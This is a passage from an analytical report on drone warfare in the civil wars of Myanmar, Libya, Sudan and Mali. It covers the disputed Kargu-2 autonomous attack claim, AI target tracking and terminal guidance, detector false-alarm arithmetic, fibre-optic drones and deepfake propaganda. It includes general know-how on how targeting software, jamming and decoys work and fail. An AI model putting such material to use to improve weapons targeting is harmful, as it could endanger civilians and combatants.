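The two sides disagree about the damage. State media reported no damage to the runways and said security forces had foiled the attack, according to AsiaOne's *Myanmar's Mandalay airport shuts after drone attack* (2026). Rising's *Myanmar resistance group says it hit a military air base* (2026) reports that the National Unity Government said its armed wing had struck the air base. Radio Free Asia's Burmese service reported the next day that a local PDF said two combat aircraft were damaged.

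The most careful account is a September 2026 analysis by DVB, a Burmese news organisation. In the attackers' video, the drones dive at hangars holding Yak-130 jets, among the air force's most effective ground-attack aircraft, but the picture cuts out when they hit protective nets. DVB thinks the explosions almost certainly damaged at least one aircraft, but the video does not show that any was destroyed. The air force reportedly had 24 of these jets, so even two damaged jets would be a twelfth of the fleet.

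DVB also reports that the attackers used FPV drones whose link to the pilot cannot be jammed, and that the KIA had recently used such drones successfully along the Irrawaddy River. If these drones become common, the army will lose much of the advantage it gained from jamming, and terminal guidance could reduce that advantage further. But attacks on air bases have been hard to repeat. In November 2024, a raid with 24 drones on a base at Meiktila damaged two light transport planes and two weapons factories. The raid took nearly a year to plan, and the resistance lost a dozen drones, including those lost in trials.

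Supply helicopters may be an easier target. The army has lost many of the roads to its outposts and relies on Russian-built Mi-17 helicopters to bring in food, ammunition and troops. The helicopters are most exposed when they hover or land, which they must do at predictable places. *Myanmar’s resistance is hunting junta helicopters at the landing zone* (Midgard OSINT Review, 2026) describes drone attacks on them in Sagaing in 2024, at Bhamo in May 2025 and in Magway in June 2026. It cites reports that resistance attacks of all kinds have damaged or destroyed six Mi-17s since 2021, but rates each individual damage claim as low-confidence. If the attacks are working, the army should start to abandon isolated outposts, even while its jets keep bombing.

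The army has begun to supply some outposts by drone, and the resistance has learned to jam those drones too. In September 2026 the Arakan Army brought down strike drones and heavy cargo drones near a besieged base in Magway, according to Burma News International's *Arakan Army Uses Electronic Warfare to Neutralize Junta Drones in Magway Region* (2026). Jamming can therefore help besiegers cut off a garrison's supplies, in addition to protecting troops from drone strikes.

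The army has also copied the resistance's FPV drones. On 7 November it began using them south of Myawaddy, on the Thai border, after stray artillery shells landed in Thailand and drew warnings from Bangkok. Resistance fighters quoted in Karen News' *Myanmar Junta Deploys FPV Suicide Drones South of Myawaddy Following Frontline Losses* (2026) said that they had shot down several of the drones, and that the army deployed them after a failed advance in which newly conscripted troops suffered heavy losses. The drones there replaced artillery that the army could no longer fire safely, and were not a sign that it was winning.

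Supplies still reach the resistance. Burma News International's *Thai Authorities Seize Advanced Drones Intended for Smuggling into Myanmar* (2026) reports that Thai police seized four FPV drones and components in the border town of Mae Sot in July 2026. One seizure does not show how much gets through, but it is consistent with Abuza's view that buyers would find other routes.

### Which ending rate moved?

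Drones probably affected the army's chance of winning at first and the resistance's chance later. In the first two years, they helped poorly armed groups survive. Arnold argues that by mid-2023 the military had missed its chance to break the uprising, which means its chance of winning in any given year had fallen. During and after Operation 1027, drones helped the resistance take fortified towns, which raised its chance of victory. From 2025, the army's jammers, aircraft and drones reduced the resistance's chance.

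The invented rates from earlier show what such a sequence could do to the length of a war:

| Stage | Government victory | Rebel victory | Settlement | Expected length if the rates then stayed the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before drones | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 4 years |
| Drones help rebels survive | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 5 years |
| Drones help rebels take towns | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 4 years |
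| The army blunts the rebels' drones | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 5 years |
| The army also regains its own chance of winning | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 4 years |

Myanmar's war in late 2026 falls between the last two rows. The army is advancing, but it is unclear whether it can win. By mid-2025 it had retaken some important towns and stretches of highway, but not the large areas it had lost. ACLED thought at the time that the army was stretched too thin for air power to shift the balance decisively.

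The reversal suggests that drones were more important to the resistance for capturing bases than for surviving. After its drone strikes fell by more than two-thirds, it lost momentum and some territory but went on fighting for nearly two more years. This conclusion is tentative because the resistance never lost all its drones and the count omits those it used in battle.

There is little sign that drones have made a settlement more likely. Min Aung Hlaing became president in April 2026 after a military-backed parliament elected him, and the resistance still has no single command that could agree to a deal. The Centre on Armed Groups' *Drone warfare and technological change in Myanmar* finds that the resistance's decentralised drone units have fragmented command further. This could prolong the war if Cunningham is right that wars last longer when more groups can block a settlement. But drones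 have also brought small groups into alliances with larger ones, which could eventually reduce the number of parties in negotiations.

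## Libya: drones in the 2019–2020 war and the first reported autonomous attack

The main fighting in Libya has stopped, unlike in Sudan and Myanmar. The 2019–2020 war began on 4 April 2019, when forces under Khalifa Haftar attacked Tripoli, and the two sides signed a ceasefire on 23 October 2020. Foreign states supplied drones to both sides. The most detailed account of how those drones performed is the *Final report of the Panel of Experts on Libya* (2021), UN document S/2021/229. The Panel monitors UN sanctions on Libya, including the arms embargo.

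### Two drone fleets over Tripoli

At the end of 2019 Haftar's Libyan National Army (LNA) held the roads into Tripoli but could not take the city. It controlled the air over most of the country with jets, attack helicopters and the Wing Loong II, a Chinese-made MALE drone supplied by the United Arab Emirates (UAE). The Tripoli government's Turkish TB2s could carry out only local strikes. The LNA could attack them on the ground at the Tripoli and Misrata airports, and its Pantsir air defence systems, also from the UAE, easily shot down those that took off.

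Even so, the LNA was stuck nearly nine months into its attack. It tried to lure the defenders out of the city into open country, where it could hit them harder, but mostly failed. The Panel judged that by then any LNA success depended on a local war of attrition.

Turkey signed a military agreement with the Tripoli government on 27 November 2019. Much of what it sent next protected the drones. By the end of January 2020 the Panel had identified six Hawk anti-aircraft missile systems, 12 anti-aircraft guns and four frigates. The frigates' missiles covered the western coast, and the Hawks covered the two airports where the TB2s were based. This ended the LNA's control of the air in the west and let Turkey land weapons without interference. Turkish advisers also reorganised how the government's forces planned operations, so that those forces could react faster than the LNA, where every military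 decision had to go to the top.

The government's forces went on the offensive on 27 March 2020. Their air defences moved along the coast with them, while TB2s and Turkish signals intelligence looked for targets. Turkish howitzers and rocket launchers outclassed the LNA's tanks and guns, which dated from the mid-twentieth century. Turkish jamming neutralised the LNA's drones. LNA crews tried to avoid the jamming by using their Pantsirs' cameras instead of radar, but still lost many of the systems. This left the LNA's troops with little protection from air attack. The government retook the western coast in April and drove the LNA from the outskirts of Tripoli by early June.

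Russia then restored the balance. MiG-29 and Su-24 jets arrived in May, and Russian private military companies operated Pantsirs for the LNA. By July the front had moved to Sirte and Jufra in central Libya, where it stopped.

| Period | Advantage in the air | Main foreign help | On the ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2019 | LNA | Emirati drones and air defences | Stalemate outside Tripoli |
| Early 2020 | Neither side in the west | Turkish ships, missiles and guns | Turkey builds up the government's forces |
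| April to June 2020 | Tripoli government | Turkish drones, jamming and artillery | LNA retreats from Tripoli |
| From mid-2020 | Neither side in central Libya | Russian jets and air defences | Stalemate at Sirte and Jufra |

### How much of this did the drones do?

The Africa Center for Strategic Studies calls the TB2s decisive. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya used the same word for Turkey's "advanced military technology" as a whole. The difference matters because the government already had TB2s in 2019, when they were failing. Calcara and colleagues found that the TB2s succeeded only with the other help Turkey provided. Similarly, the LNA failed to take the capital despite its drones, jets and control of the air.

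The comparison cannot isolate the TB2s' effect in 2020, because Turkey also sent artillery and advisers, and at least 4,000 Syrian fighters served under the Tripoli government's command. But the drones probably contributed more than missile strikes, since the howitzer crews needed a way to find targets.

The LNA lost even though its sponsors kept supporting it. Between mid-January and early May 2020, the Panel logged about 100 suspicious cargo flights by a single Kazakh airline, most from the UAE to Libya. Both sides were receiving more foreign help, and for a few months Turkey's was more effective.

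### A shorter war or a frozen one?

The fighting lasted about eighteen and a half months, less than half the 40-month average that Balcells and Kalyvas found for conventional wars. But the dispute over who governs Libya goes back to the fall of Muammar Gaddafi in 2011 and is still unresolved after 15 years. Libya would therefore count as evidence that drones go with short wars if researchers code 2019–2020 as a separate war, but as evidence that they go with long ones if researchers code a single conflict since 2011.

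Foreign drones helped save the weaker side from defeat, as the prolongation view holds, and the war might have ended in an LNA victory had Tripoli fallen. But the LNA was not close to winning when Turkey intervened. Turkish help broke a stalemate, and the ceasefire came less than 11 months after the Turkish agreement. Turkey first cut the LNA's chance of victory and raised the government's. Russia's jets then cut the government's chance of taking the east. With both chances low, the war could have continued, but the two sides agreed to a ceasefire.

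Of the three wars, this one best supports Zartman's idea that a painful stalemate leads to talks. Each side had tried to defeat the other and failed, and each now faced a foreign power's air defences. Money also mattered. The LNA had seized major oil terminals and fields in January 2020, blocking exports, and a deal to freeze oil revenue temporarily helped end the blockade during the ceasefire talks. Drones contributed to the military stalemate but not to the oil deal.

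The drones also do not easily explain why the country is still divided. UN News' *Libya* (2026) traces the present split to the elections planned for December 2021, which Libya's authorities postponed indefinitely. The government in Tripoli has resisted efforts to replace it, and Haftar supports a rival authority in the east. That dispute arose more than a year after the ceasefire. Foreign air power may still help to preserve the division, because it makes a new offensive risky for either side and so reduces the pressure to compromise. If so, the drones that helped to end the fighting in 2020 have also helped to leave the conflict unresolved.

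Foreign forces remain in Libya and are fighting other wars there. Magdy and Kullab (2026) reported in *Libyan army vows retaliation after 2 naval officers die of wounds* that two Ukrainian sea drones hit a Russian corvette at the Benghazi naval base, in LNA territory, on 22 November 2026. Two Libyan naval officers died. Officials affiliated with the LNA said the drones came from a Ukrainian-run base in western Libya. The LNA promised to retaliate against Ukraine, so a foreign conflict could restart fighting between Libyans.

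### The Kargu-2 claim

The first attack on people by an autonomous weapon may also have taken place in this war. The Kargu-2, made by the Turkish company STM, is a small quadcopter that dives at a target and explodes. In paragraph 63 of its report, the UN Panel of Experts on Libya wrote that large drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" hunted down LNA convoys and retreating troops. It said the autonomous weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator, and called this a true "fire, forget and find" capability.

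The report came out in March 2021 but attracted little notice until about two months later, when news outlets reported that killer robots might have hunted people for the first time. James Vincent examined the story in The Verge that June. Rešlová reprints his article in *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a Red Cross teaching case.

The Panel offered little public evidence for the claim. The paragraph that makes it gives no date, place or unit for any Kargu-2 attack, and the annex it cites on the weapon is a single infographic. A footnote to the whole passage on the course of the war lists sources including confidential military sources, UN reporting, two think-tank studies and social media commentary, but does not indicate which supports the sentence on autonomy. The confidential sources may have had good evidence, but outsiders cannot check it.

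The Panel did not write that a Kargu-2 killed anyone. In a later paragraph, it used the phrase "significant casualties" to describe Pantsir air defence systems, but Vincent's article cites the phrase as referring to Haftar's forces. The phrase is therefore not evidence of deaths. Howitzers and rockets were hitting the same retreating forces, so it would be hard to attribute any particular death to one weapon.

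It is just as unclear how the Panel established that the weapons acted autonomously. A drone that needs no data link could be capable of autonomous engagement or only of terminal guidance. The word "find" suggests autonomous engagement, but "programmed to attack" describes how someone set the weapon up, not what it did in flight. The Panel also wrote that the weapons "remotely engaged" their targets, which normally suggests an operator.

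STM's description of the drone is consistent with either reading. The company advertises onboard machine-learning software that can respond to stationary or moving targets, including vehicles and people, but operators can also fly the drone manually. The advertising does not show which mode operators used in Libya or how well the software worked there.

Two analysts Vincent interviewed read the passage differently. Zachary Kallenborn thought it "heavily implies" that the drones used machine learning to pick targets. Jack McDonald, of King's College London, accepted that the Kargu-2 could be used autonomously but said, "we don't necessarily know if it was." McDonald has the stronger case on the published evidence. Kallenborn explained why better evidence may never appear: "The Kargu-2 used autonomously will look exactly like a Kargu-2 used manually." Only the drone's software records or its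 operators could show which way it was used.

Some critics doubt that the Kargu-2 attack, even if it happened, would have been the first autonomous one. The Israeli Harpy, a loitering munition from the 1980s, circles for up to nine hours and dives at any air defence radar it detects, without a person choosing the particular radar. The Panel also recorded a transfer of Harpys to the Tripoli government's side in April 2020. It credited drones and autonomous weapons together with defeating the Pantsirs, which use radar, and a radar-seeking weapon seems better suited to that than a small drone built to attack people. Another weapon may therefore have been responsible for some of the success that readers attributed to the Kargu-2.

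The Kargu-2 would stand out because it could pick out people from camera images. Civilians rarely carry powerful radars, as Kallenborn pointed out, but image software could mistake a child for a soldier. Hitoshi Nasu, a professor of international law, argues in the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) that this makes the argument over a first death a distraction. The law of war protects fighters who are wounded or surrendering, and the Panel described attacks on retreating troops, many of whom may have been wounded or trying to surrender. Software might not recognise that a soldier is unconscious or too badly hurt to drop a rifle. Nasu argues that commanders could use such a drone lawfully if they kept it to areas without civilians and it could spare wounded and surrendering fighters. The Panel did not record whether anyone in Libya took such precautions.

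Turkey supplied the drones, and they were used on the recognised government's side, so even if they attacked autonomously, the episode is not evidence that non-state armed groups had autonomous weapons in 2020. It is also weak evidence that autonomy affected the length of the war. The Panel dated its identification of the Kargu-2 transfer to 27 May 2020, when the LNA was already retreating and the siege was days from ending. The drones may have arrived earlier, but the air defences, jamming and TB2s had turned the campaign against the LNA well before that date.

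### The Zawiya attacks of August 2026

Drones are now part of rivalries inside western Libya too. In August 2026 they repeatedly struck Zawiya, a city about 50 kilometres west of Tripoli that has the country's second-largest refinery. On 8 August a drone hit a naphtha tank at the refinery, according to the Egyptian news site Vetogate. Naharnet's *Drone strike sparks massive blaze at Libya's Zawiya refinery* (2026) reported that another drone set fire to a petrol tank two days later, and that it burned through the night. The state oil corporation warned that it might shut the refinery completely, according to Reuters' *Libya's NOC warns of force majeure, Zawiya refinery shutdown* (2026). The corporation then reported a strike on a diesel tank, where crews contained the fire, according to Xinhua's *New drone strike targets fuel storage tanks at Zawiya refinery* (2026). ABC News' *Drone strike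 in western Libya torches a power substation, triggering outages* (2026) reported that a further strike knocked out a power plant.

The analyst Jalel Harchaoui said in Naharnet's *What Libya's intel chief death and drone attacks mean for reunification* (2026) that the attackers used cheap quadcopters and that the strikes were easy to carry out. The damage was large relative to the drones' price. Authorities said the burning tank held 4.5 million litres of petrol, while the company that runs the depot said 13 million. Libyans lost power and water and queued for fuel.

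Nobody claimed responsibility for the strikes. Radio France Internationale (RFI), in allAfrica's *Libye* (2026), identified the weapons from photographs and video as Ukrainian-made FPV drones. It reported that Prime Minister Abdul Hamid Dbeibah's government had bought such drones and already used them against militias in Zawiya. Some Libyans blamed a militia loyal to Dbeibah, who promised to hold the attackers accountable. RFI also reported that staff left the power plant on the morning of the attack, and that the strikes stopped suddenly after officials close to Dbeibah met a hostile Zawiya militia leader on 11 August.

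All of this is circumstantial. The type of drone suggests who had access to the weapons, but not who flew them. FPV drones usually reach about 20 kilometres, so the pilots were probably near Zawiya, and a launch from Haftar's territory in the east is very unlikely. The short range also counts against a direct launch from the pro-government brigade base near Tripoli's airport, where RFI's military sources reported Ukrainian drone launchers. A team from that base could have driven closer, but so could a rival group with its own drones. The government also had reason to avoid blackouts that would turn the public against it.

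On 6 September the government announced that it had arrested five people, Libyans and foreigners, without naming them. It said they belonged to a cell that had also planned attacks on political and military leaders, according to the Arabic-language outlet Alhurra. In a later RFI report published on allAfrica, Ahmad Hamza, who heads a Libyan human rights institution, dismissed the announcement as a diversion. He said the defence ministry had brought in Ukrainian experts to operate one-way attack drones and train armed groups to use them, so the authorities had either ordered the strikes or been complicit in them. But if several groups did receive that training, one of them could have acted alone.

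The attacks came while the United States was trying to reunify Libya's institutions, including its armed forces. Harchaoui said Haftar's son Saddam had been willing to share a defence ministry with Tripoli, but that the mood changed completely after 10 August. On the same day as the refinery fire, a car bomb in Benghazi killed the LNA's intelligence chief. That bombing probably did more to harden the LNA's position than the drones, which struck its rivals' territory.

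## How much of the work is done by AI?

CSIS reported in June 2026 that a typical FPV strike in Ukraine takes three to six people. They include a pilot for each drone, an operator who watches the sensor feeds, an engineer who prepares the explosive and a commander who decides whether to attack. Software has begun to do part of the pilot's job. Armed groups with the same software could use less skilled pilots and would lose fewer drones to jamming. Jamming helped to end the Myanmar resistance's lead in the air after early 2024.

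Most of the evidence that such software works comes from Ukraine. In civil wars, the best-documented use of AI is for propaganda.

### How the software follows a target

A detector, which is a neural network trained on many labelled pictures, examines each frame of the drone's video. It draws a box around anything that resembles the objects in those pictures and gives each box a label and a confidence score, such as "truck, 0.82". The score shows how strongly the image matches what the network learned in training, not the probability that the truck belongs to an enemy. The software ignores boxes that score below a set threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but makes the software miss more real targets.

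A tracker then follows one object, such as a truck, from frame to frame. It predicts where the truck should appear next and looks nearby for the best match. Steering software measures how far the truck is from the centre of the picture and turns the drone to re-centre the truck.

Terminal guidance can work without a detector, because the tracker only has to follow whatever the pilot has marked, whether that is a tank or a bus. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) describes Russian and Ukrainian drones that work this way and cannot tell targets apart by themselves.

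The software helps most at the end of the flight, when a radio-controlled drone often loses its link because the ground blocks the signal or a jammer is near the target. Litnarovych's *Ukraine Is Training AI to Hunt Russian Targets* describes Ukrainian drones that use machine vision over the final several hundred metres.

In March 2025 CSIS found that such functions raised the success rate of strikes from around 10 to 20 percent to around 70 to 80 percent. An increase from 15 to 75 percent would reduce the average number of drones used per successful strike from 6.7 to 1.3. This would greatly help a group that struggles to replace its drones, as Myanmar's resistance does.

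But CSIS relied on interviews with Ukrainian officials and with manufacturers, who had products to sell. Ukrainian forces also counted a strike as successful if it landed within a "reasonable radius" rather than on an exact point. The Institute for the Study of War cites a manufacturer who had tested machine vision for almost two years and in May 2025 still called it "raw". That manufacturer's small drones had trouble following moving targets, and their cameras could not recognise a target from 500 metres away. CSIS, however, reported an average recognition range of about a kilometre in combat. Both ranges could be right, since the drones and software varied widely.

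Jammers can also defeat the software if they are placed along the front line rather than beside the target, because the drone may lose its link before its camera picks up anything to lock on to.

### How it fails

A tracker can lose its target when smoke, dust or fog hides it. The tracker may then lock on to something that looks similar, which may be why the Russian Lancet-3 mentioned earlier hit a pile of debris.

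Inflatable decoys like those that fool detectors in Ukraine have also appeared in Mali's civil war. In July 2025 Mali's government displayed inflatable pickup trucks believed to have belonged to separatist rebels, according to an AFP article carried by Space War. Good software can sometimes spot a decoy that fools a person, but developers have to keep retraining their models on new footage as each side changes its disguises.

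A lack of suitable training data is a bigger obstacle outside Ukraine. Ukrainian companies can draw on years of footage of Russian tanks and guns, but that footage would include few Sudanese vehicles, and the RSF's gun trucks look much like civilian pickups. A model trained on it might perform badly in Darfur even if it did well in a demonstration.

People are harder to classify than vehicles. Fighters may wear no uniform, and from the air a farmer's tool can look like a rifle. Whether someone is a lawful target depends on who they are and what they are doing, and a picture may show neither. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems*, a talk at a Red Cross conference, Conroy (2024) warned that systems based on machine learning "can be very unreliable", but thought that autonomous weapons could be highly reliable at narrow tasks, such as defending a ship at close range.

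Even a fairly accurate detector will flag mostly civilians where fighters are rare. Suppose that 10 of the 1,000 people in a town are fighters. A detector finds 90 percent of fighters and wrongly flags 5 percent of everyone else. It therefore flags 9 fighters and about 50 of the 990 civilians. Only 9 of its 59 alerts are right, or about 15 percent. In general:

share of alerts that are right = (0.90 × fighters) / (0.90 × fighters + 0.05 × civilians)

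The result depends heavily on where the drone is looking. These numbers are invented too:

| Place | Fighters per 1,000 people | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town | 10 | 9 | About 50 | 15% |
| Town with a large garrison | 100 | 90 | 45 | 67% |
| Trench line | 900 | 810 | 5 | 99% |

The detector is equally good in all three places. A company that tested it on the trench line could truthfully report that 99 percent of its alerts were right, but about six in seven alerts in the town would be wrong. Cutting the false alarm rate from 5 percent to 1 percent would still leave about 10 false alerts in the town, so only about half of the alerts there would be right.

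A person who checks each alert can catch some of these errors, especially if they have other information, such as which building the fighters use. If they see only the same blurred picture, they may make the same mistakes.

Terminal guidance avoids the problem of AI choosing the wrong target, because a person chooses it. But people also choose badly, and sometimes they choose to hit civilians, so human decisions alone could explain the strikes on markets and hospitals in Sudan.

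### Ukraine in 2025 and 2026

In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War found that neither Russia nor Ukraine was using AI drones on a large scale. In 2024 Ukraine had begun buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, equal to about 0.5 percent of the nearly 2 million drones it built that year.

A year later, CSIS described automatic target recognition and help with navigation as routine in Ukraine. Its June 2026 analysis is less clear about full autonomy. It finds that no one has fielded "true end-to-end edge autonomy", meaning a drone that can take a goal, plan its route, find a target and choose how to strike it, all without outside help. But it later describes Russia as "already fielding fully autonomous systems".

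The definitions may explain part of this contradiction. A drone that follows a route planned by people but picks its own target would be capable of autonomous engagement without having end-to-end autonomy. In 2025, the Institute for the Study of War described a Russian drone that reportedly selected and struck targets without an operator's approval. Russian forces were reportedly launching 30 to 50 of these drones a day in test groups of two to six.

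Autonomous engagement has therefore probably begun in Ukraine, but people still do most of the work. Even a drone that chooses its own target needs a crew to prepare it and commanders to decide where to send it.

### What armed groups are known to use

The table covers AI use by both sides in four civil wars. A use counts as documented only if outsiders can check it, for example against a recording or a recovered drone. It counts as reported if a source describes it as fact without checkable evidence. The last column lists possibilities.

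| War | Documented | Reported | Feared or possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudan | Cloned voices and fake videos | Drone swarms, "algorithmic targeting" and AI-enabled commercial drones | Machine vision on imported attack drones |
| Myanmar | None known | AI-enabled commercial drones | Terminal guidance that makes jammers less useful |
| Libya | None known | Autonomous attacks with the Kargu-2, by the recognised government's side | Terminal guidance on imported FPV drones |
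| Mali | None known | None known | Machine learning in jihadist drone strikes |

Very little evidence supports the reports of AI use in Sudan. ACCORD's *AI-Powered Early Warning Systems and the Governance of Autonomous Surveillance Technologies* asserts that AI-enabled swarms have entered the war and can strike "with minimal human oversight". It does not identify the drones or any swarm attack. Its example of algorithmic targeting is the attack on Kalogi, but it offers no evidence that an algorithm chose the target. It also dates the attack to December 2024, a year earlier than the UN mission does.

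The word "swarm" may cause part of the confusion. Sudan Tribune's *Sudan drone warfare kills thousands as both sides secure advanced technology* (2026) uses it for several one-way attack drones that hit a meeting at an army centre and killed at least 27 people. Separate crews can launch several drones at once, but in the technical sense, a swarm is a group of drones that communicate and coordinate with one another. CSIS found that such swarms were still at the stage of small experiments in Ukraine in March 2025.

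In the talk, Conroy also mentioned "AI-enabled commercial off the shelf drones" in Sudan and Myanmar but gave no evidence. This is probably true in a weak sense, because many consumer drones have software that avoids obstacles or follows a person while filming. That does not show that anyone in either country used such software to guide an attack.

Sudan Tribune's survey of the drones in the war, based partly on interviews with former air force pilots, covers range, weapons and endurance but lists no AI guidance for either side. This is weak evidence that neither side uses it, since the pilots may not have known what software the imported drones carried.

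The Sudanese army has a reason to want software that recognises targets. The RSF uses a Belarusian system to jam and mislead the army's drones, according to Africa Defense Forum's *Drones Take On Growing Role in Sudan's Conflict as Technology Advances* (2025). The army responded with the Safrouq, a one-way attack drone with a range of 600 kilometres. Sudan Tribune's *Sudan's army, RSF escalate conflict with advanced drone warfare* (2025) reports that it has protection against jamming and false positioning signals. The military sources who described the drone did not mention AI. Its protection against jamming is not evidence of AI, because a drone can resist jamming without software that recognises targets.

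The army used more than 11 drones for scouting and strikes when it retook the city of Bara in 2025. A former pilot said the drones split RSF units into smaller groups that were easier to bombard. The drones contributed a lot to the ground battle, but nothing in this account requires AI.

Myanmar's resistance has an even stronger reason to want AI terminal guidance, because it has lost drones to jamming. But the Centre on Armed Groups finds that resistance groups increasingly depend on cheap adaptations and are falling behind the army. The army's newer drones use Russian and Chinese technology. If AI guidance reaches this war, the army may well get it first.

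Small Wars Journal's *Violent Non-State Actors and Generative AI in Warfare* (2026) suggests that JNIM "may already" be using machine learning offline to improve drone strikes, but it does not describe the software or identify a strike. It also calls most uses of AI by such groups beyond propaganda and recruitment "largely aspirational", which fits the evidence better.

### What wreckage can and cannot prove

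Few investigators have examined drones from these wars for AI, which could partly explain the lack of documented cases. Comparisons of wreckage, like the one Zaidan cites from Port Sudan, can connect attacks or identify a manufacturer, but they don't show whether a person or software chose the target.

An intact drone is much more useful than fragments for working out how much its AI does. Frontliner's *How Russia's approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine* reports that the first Shahed with a camera, an AI module and a radio control link was confirmed in combat in June 2025. In October 2025, Ukrainian forces intercepted a Russian drone that could select targets by itself.

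A drone's equipment shows only what the drone could do. A camera and a powerful processor might help it navigate, follow a marked target or search for one. If the software survives, investigators may be able to tell which of these tasks it was built for, but developers can encrypt it. CSIS found that Ukrainian companies do this to keep Russia from copying their work. As with the Kargu-2 in Libya, only the operators or a record of the flight could show whether a person confirmed the target.

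Investigators can rule out AI guidance from a drone's wreckage more easily than they can prove it. A drone recovered intact with no camera or other sensor cannot have recognised a target by sight. But an attack drone usually destroys much of itself, so a missing camera may have been blown apart.

### Fibre-optic drones

A fibre-optic drone unwinds a thin glass cable as it flies. The cable carries the video to the pilot and the pilot's commands to the drone, so there is no radio link to jam. The pilot steers all the way to the target, so the drone needs no AI.

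Controlling a drone by fibre-optic cable costs a couple of hundred dollars, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Fiber-Connected Military Drones Are Rewriting Modern Warfare* (2026), which reports that most models carry 10 to 29 kilometres of cable. In RUSI's *Fibre-optic drones reshaped the war in Ukraine* (2026), an expert describes cables of up to 50 kilometres.

| Drone | Who steers at the end | Effect of jamming the control link | Pilot's skill | Typical failure |
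|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio-controlled FPV | Pilot | Often breaks control | High | Lost signal |
| Fibre-optic FPV | Pilot | None | High | Broken or snagged cable |
| FPV with terminal guidance | Software | Serious until the drone has locked on | Lower | Locks on to the wrong object |

Russia and Ukraine both turned to fibre-optic drones when machine vision proved difficult. The Institute for the Study of War found that, from mid-2024, these drones created new problems for Ukrainian troops because they were precise, resistant to jamming and simple enough to make in large numbers.

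Armed groups soon adopted fibre-optic drones too. Mali's separatist FLA released pictures of one in July 2025, about a year after the Russians began using them successfully. Africa Defense Forum's *Malian Insurgents Attack With Drones* (2026) calls the FLA the first non-state group in the Sahel to adopt the technology. Fenix Insight's *Rising Use of One-Way Attack FPV Drones by State and Non-State Actors* also lists the PKK, a Kurdish group, in Iraqi Kurdistan and armed groups in Myanmar as users.

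Myanmar's resistance also chose fibre-optic FPV drones to evade the army's jammers, according to Narang (2025), a retired Indian brigadier who studies drones. Grey Dynamics' *Colombia Drone Warfare* reports that guerrillas in Colombia are turning to them for the same reason. Hezbollah has adopted them too, and such drones have killed Israeli soldiers in southern Lebanon.

The cable removes one of the main reasons for an armed group to want AI. But it does not help a group that lacks skilled pilots, and drones on a cable cannot replace those that fly hundreds of kilometres, so AI guidance could still make a difference in both cases.

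### Will guidance software reach armed groups soon?

Some terrorism researchers expect armed groups to copy AI-assisted targeting from Ukraine. They argue that such groups tend to adopt drone technology in sudden bursts. Attempts to build attack drones achieved little for years. Then, in the mid-2010s, the Islamic State turned consumer quadcopters into bombers within a few years, and groups in Africa and Asia copied it.

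The technology has also become more accessible. CSIS found that Ukrainian developers save time and money by adapting open-source vision software and training small models for particular tasks.

Developing guidance software is still much harder than learning to use it. Ukraine has had years of combat to test its software, yet the Institute for the Study of War reported that the country was short of computing power and people with AI experience. CSIS found that adapting one company's software to a new type of drone could take several weeks. AI models that write code may ease the shortage of programmers, but they cannot provide footage from the war in which the software will be used or replace test flights.

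The Carnegie Endowment (2026) says that even the United States would find it hard to mass-produce autonomous drones, partly because alternatives to Chinese components do not yet exist. This obstacle matters less to armed groups, because they can use Chinese parts if they can get them, and a few hundred guided drones could make a difference in a war like Myanmar's.

Kempkey and colleagues argue that "What has transferred so far is human skill, not AI knowledge." They cite Mexico's drug cartels, which carried out only 5 drone attacks in 2020 but 107 the following year. The cartels made 233 attacks in 2022, then 260 in just the first six months of 2023. This growth came before reports that people linked to cartels had joined Ukraine's foreign legion to learn to fly FPV drones. The cartels had therefore expanded their attacks very quickly without that training, and nothing in the figures suggests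 that they needed AI.

The spread of fibre-optic drones partly supports both sides. The method reached rebels in the Sahara only about a year after it was proven in Ukraine, so those who expect fast copying are right about the speed. But the rebels copied a way of controlling drones through a cable, which still requires a skilled pilot.

Armed groups may not need AI knowledge if the software comes preinstalled. A foreign government that supplies long-range drones could include machine vision, and the group would only have to learn how to use it. This seems the most likely way for the RSF to get AI, since it already gets advanced weapons and foreign crews from abroad. Kempkey and colleagues make their forecasts conditional on armed groups gaining access to capable AI and decline to predict when that will happen.

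If only one side in a civil war had guidance software, it could help that side win. If both sides had it, it could make moving troops and vehicles more dangerous, which would probably lengthen the war unless the losses led to a settlement.

### Targeting tools and chatbots

AI software that runs on an ordinary computer could reach armed groups sooner than autonomous drones. The Carnegie Endowment notes that software-only AI tools are simpler to build and scale up. They do not have to fit on a small drone or work within its battery life.

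The usefulness of a targeting tool depends on the information it receives. Ukraine's Delta system combines drone video, commercial satellite images, sound sensors and reports from civilians. A rebel unit with three quadcopters has much less to analyse, and its commander can watch the video directly. The RSF would have more use for a targeting tool if its backers supplied satellite images or intercepted messages, but no public evidence shows that the RSF has such a tool.

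If an army used AI software to choose targets, the strikes themselves would not show it. Only documents, computers or people from the army's headquarters could reveal it, so it is hard to tell whether AI has sped up the fighting.

A chatbot can translate instructions, explain a fault or help write software. Many of Myanmar's drone makers learned from online tutorials before chatbots were common, so it is unclear how much one would have added. A chatbot cannot give a pilot practice or get a shipment across a closed border. Later models may help more, depending partly on the limits developers build into them.

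Kempkey and colleagues take the danger of AI-assisted terrorism more seriously. Citing documented plots in which attackers used AI, they expect it to increase both the number of attempted attacks and the share that succeed, but they think practical barriers will limit how severe the attacks become. A war effort involves even more practical work than a single attack, since it has to keep thousands of fighters supplied for years.

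### Fake voices and videos in Sudan

By contrast, there is good evidence that propaganda in Sudan has used generative AI. In October 2023, a TikTok channel linked to the RSF began releasing supposedly leaked recordings of Omar al-Bashir, the president overthrown in 2019, criticising Burhan. According to Small Wars Journal, the recordings imitated Bashir's voice using old audio and news reports. The article claims that they led some of Bashir's supporters to abandon the army, but gives no evidence of how many.

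In March 2024 a fake recording appeared to show Burhan ordering the mass killing of civilians. Users played it more than 230,000 times, and several Sudanese politicians shared it. The next month, users spread an AI-generated picture of a university building that the army had supposedly bombed.

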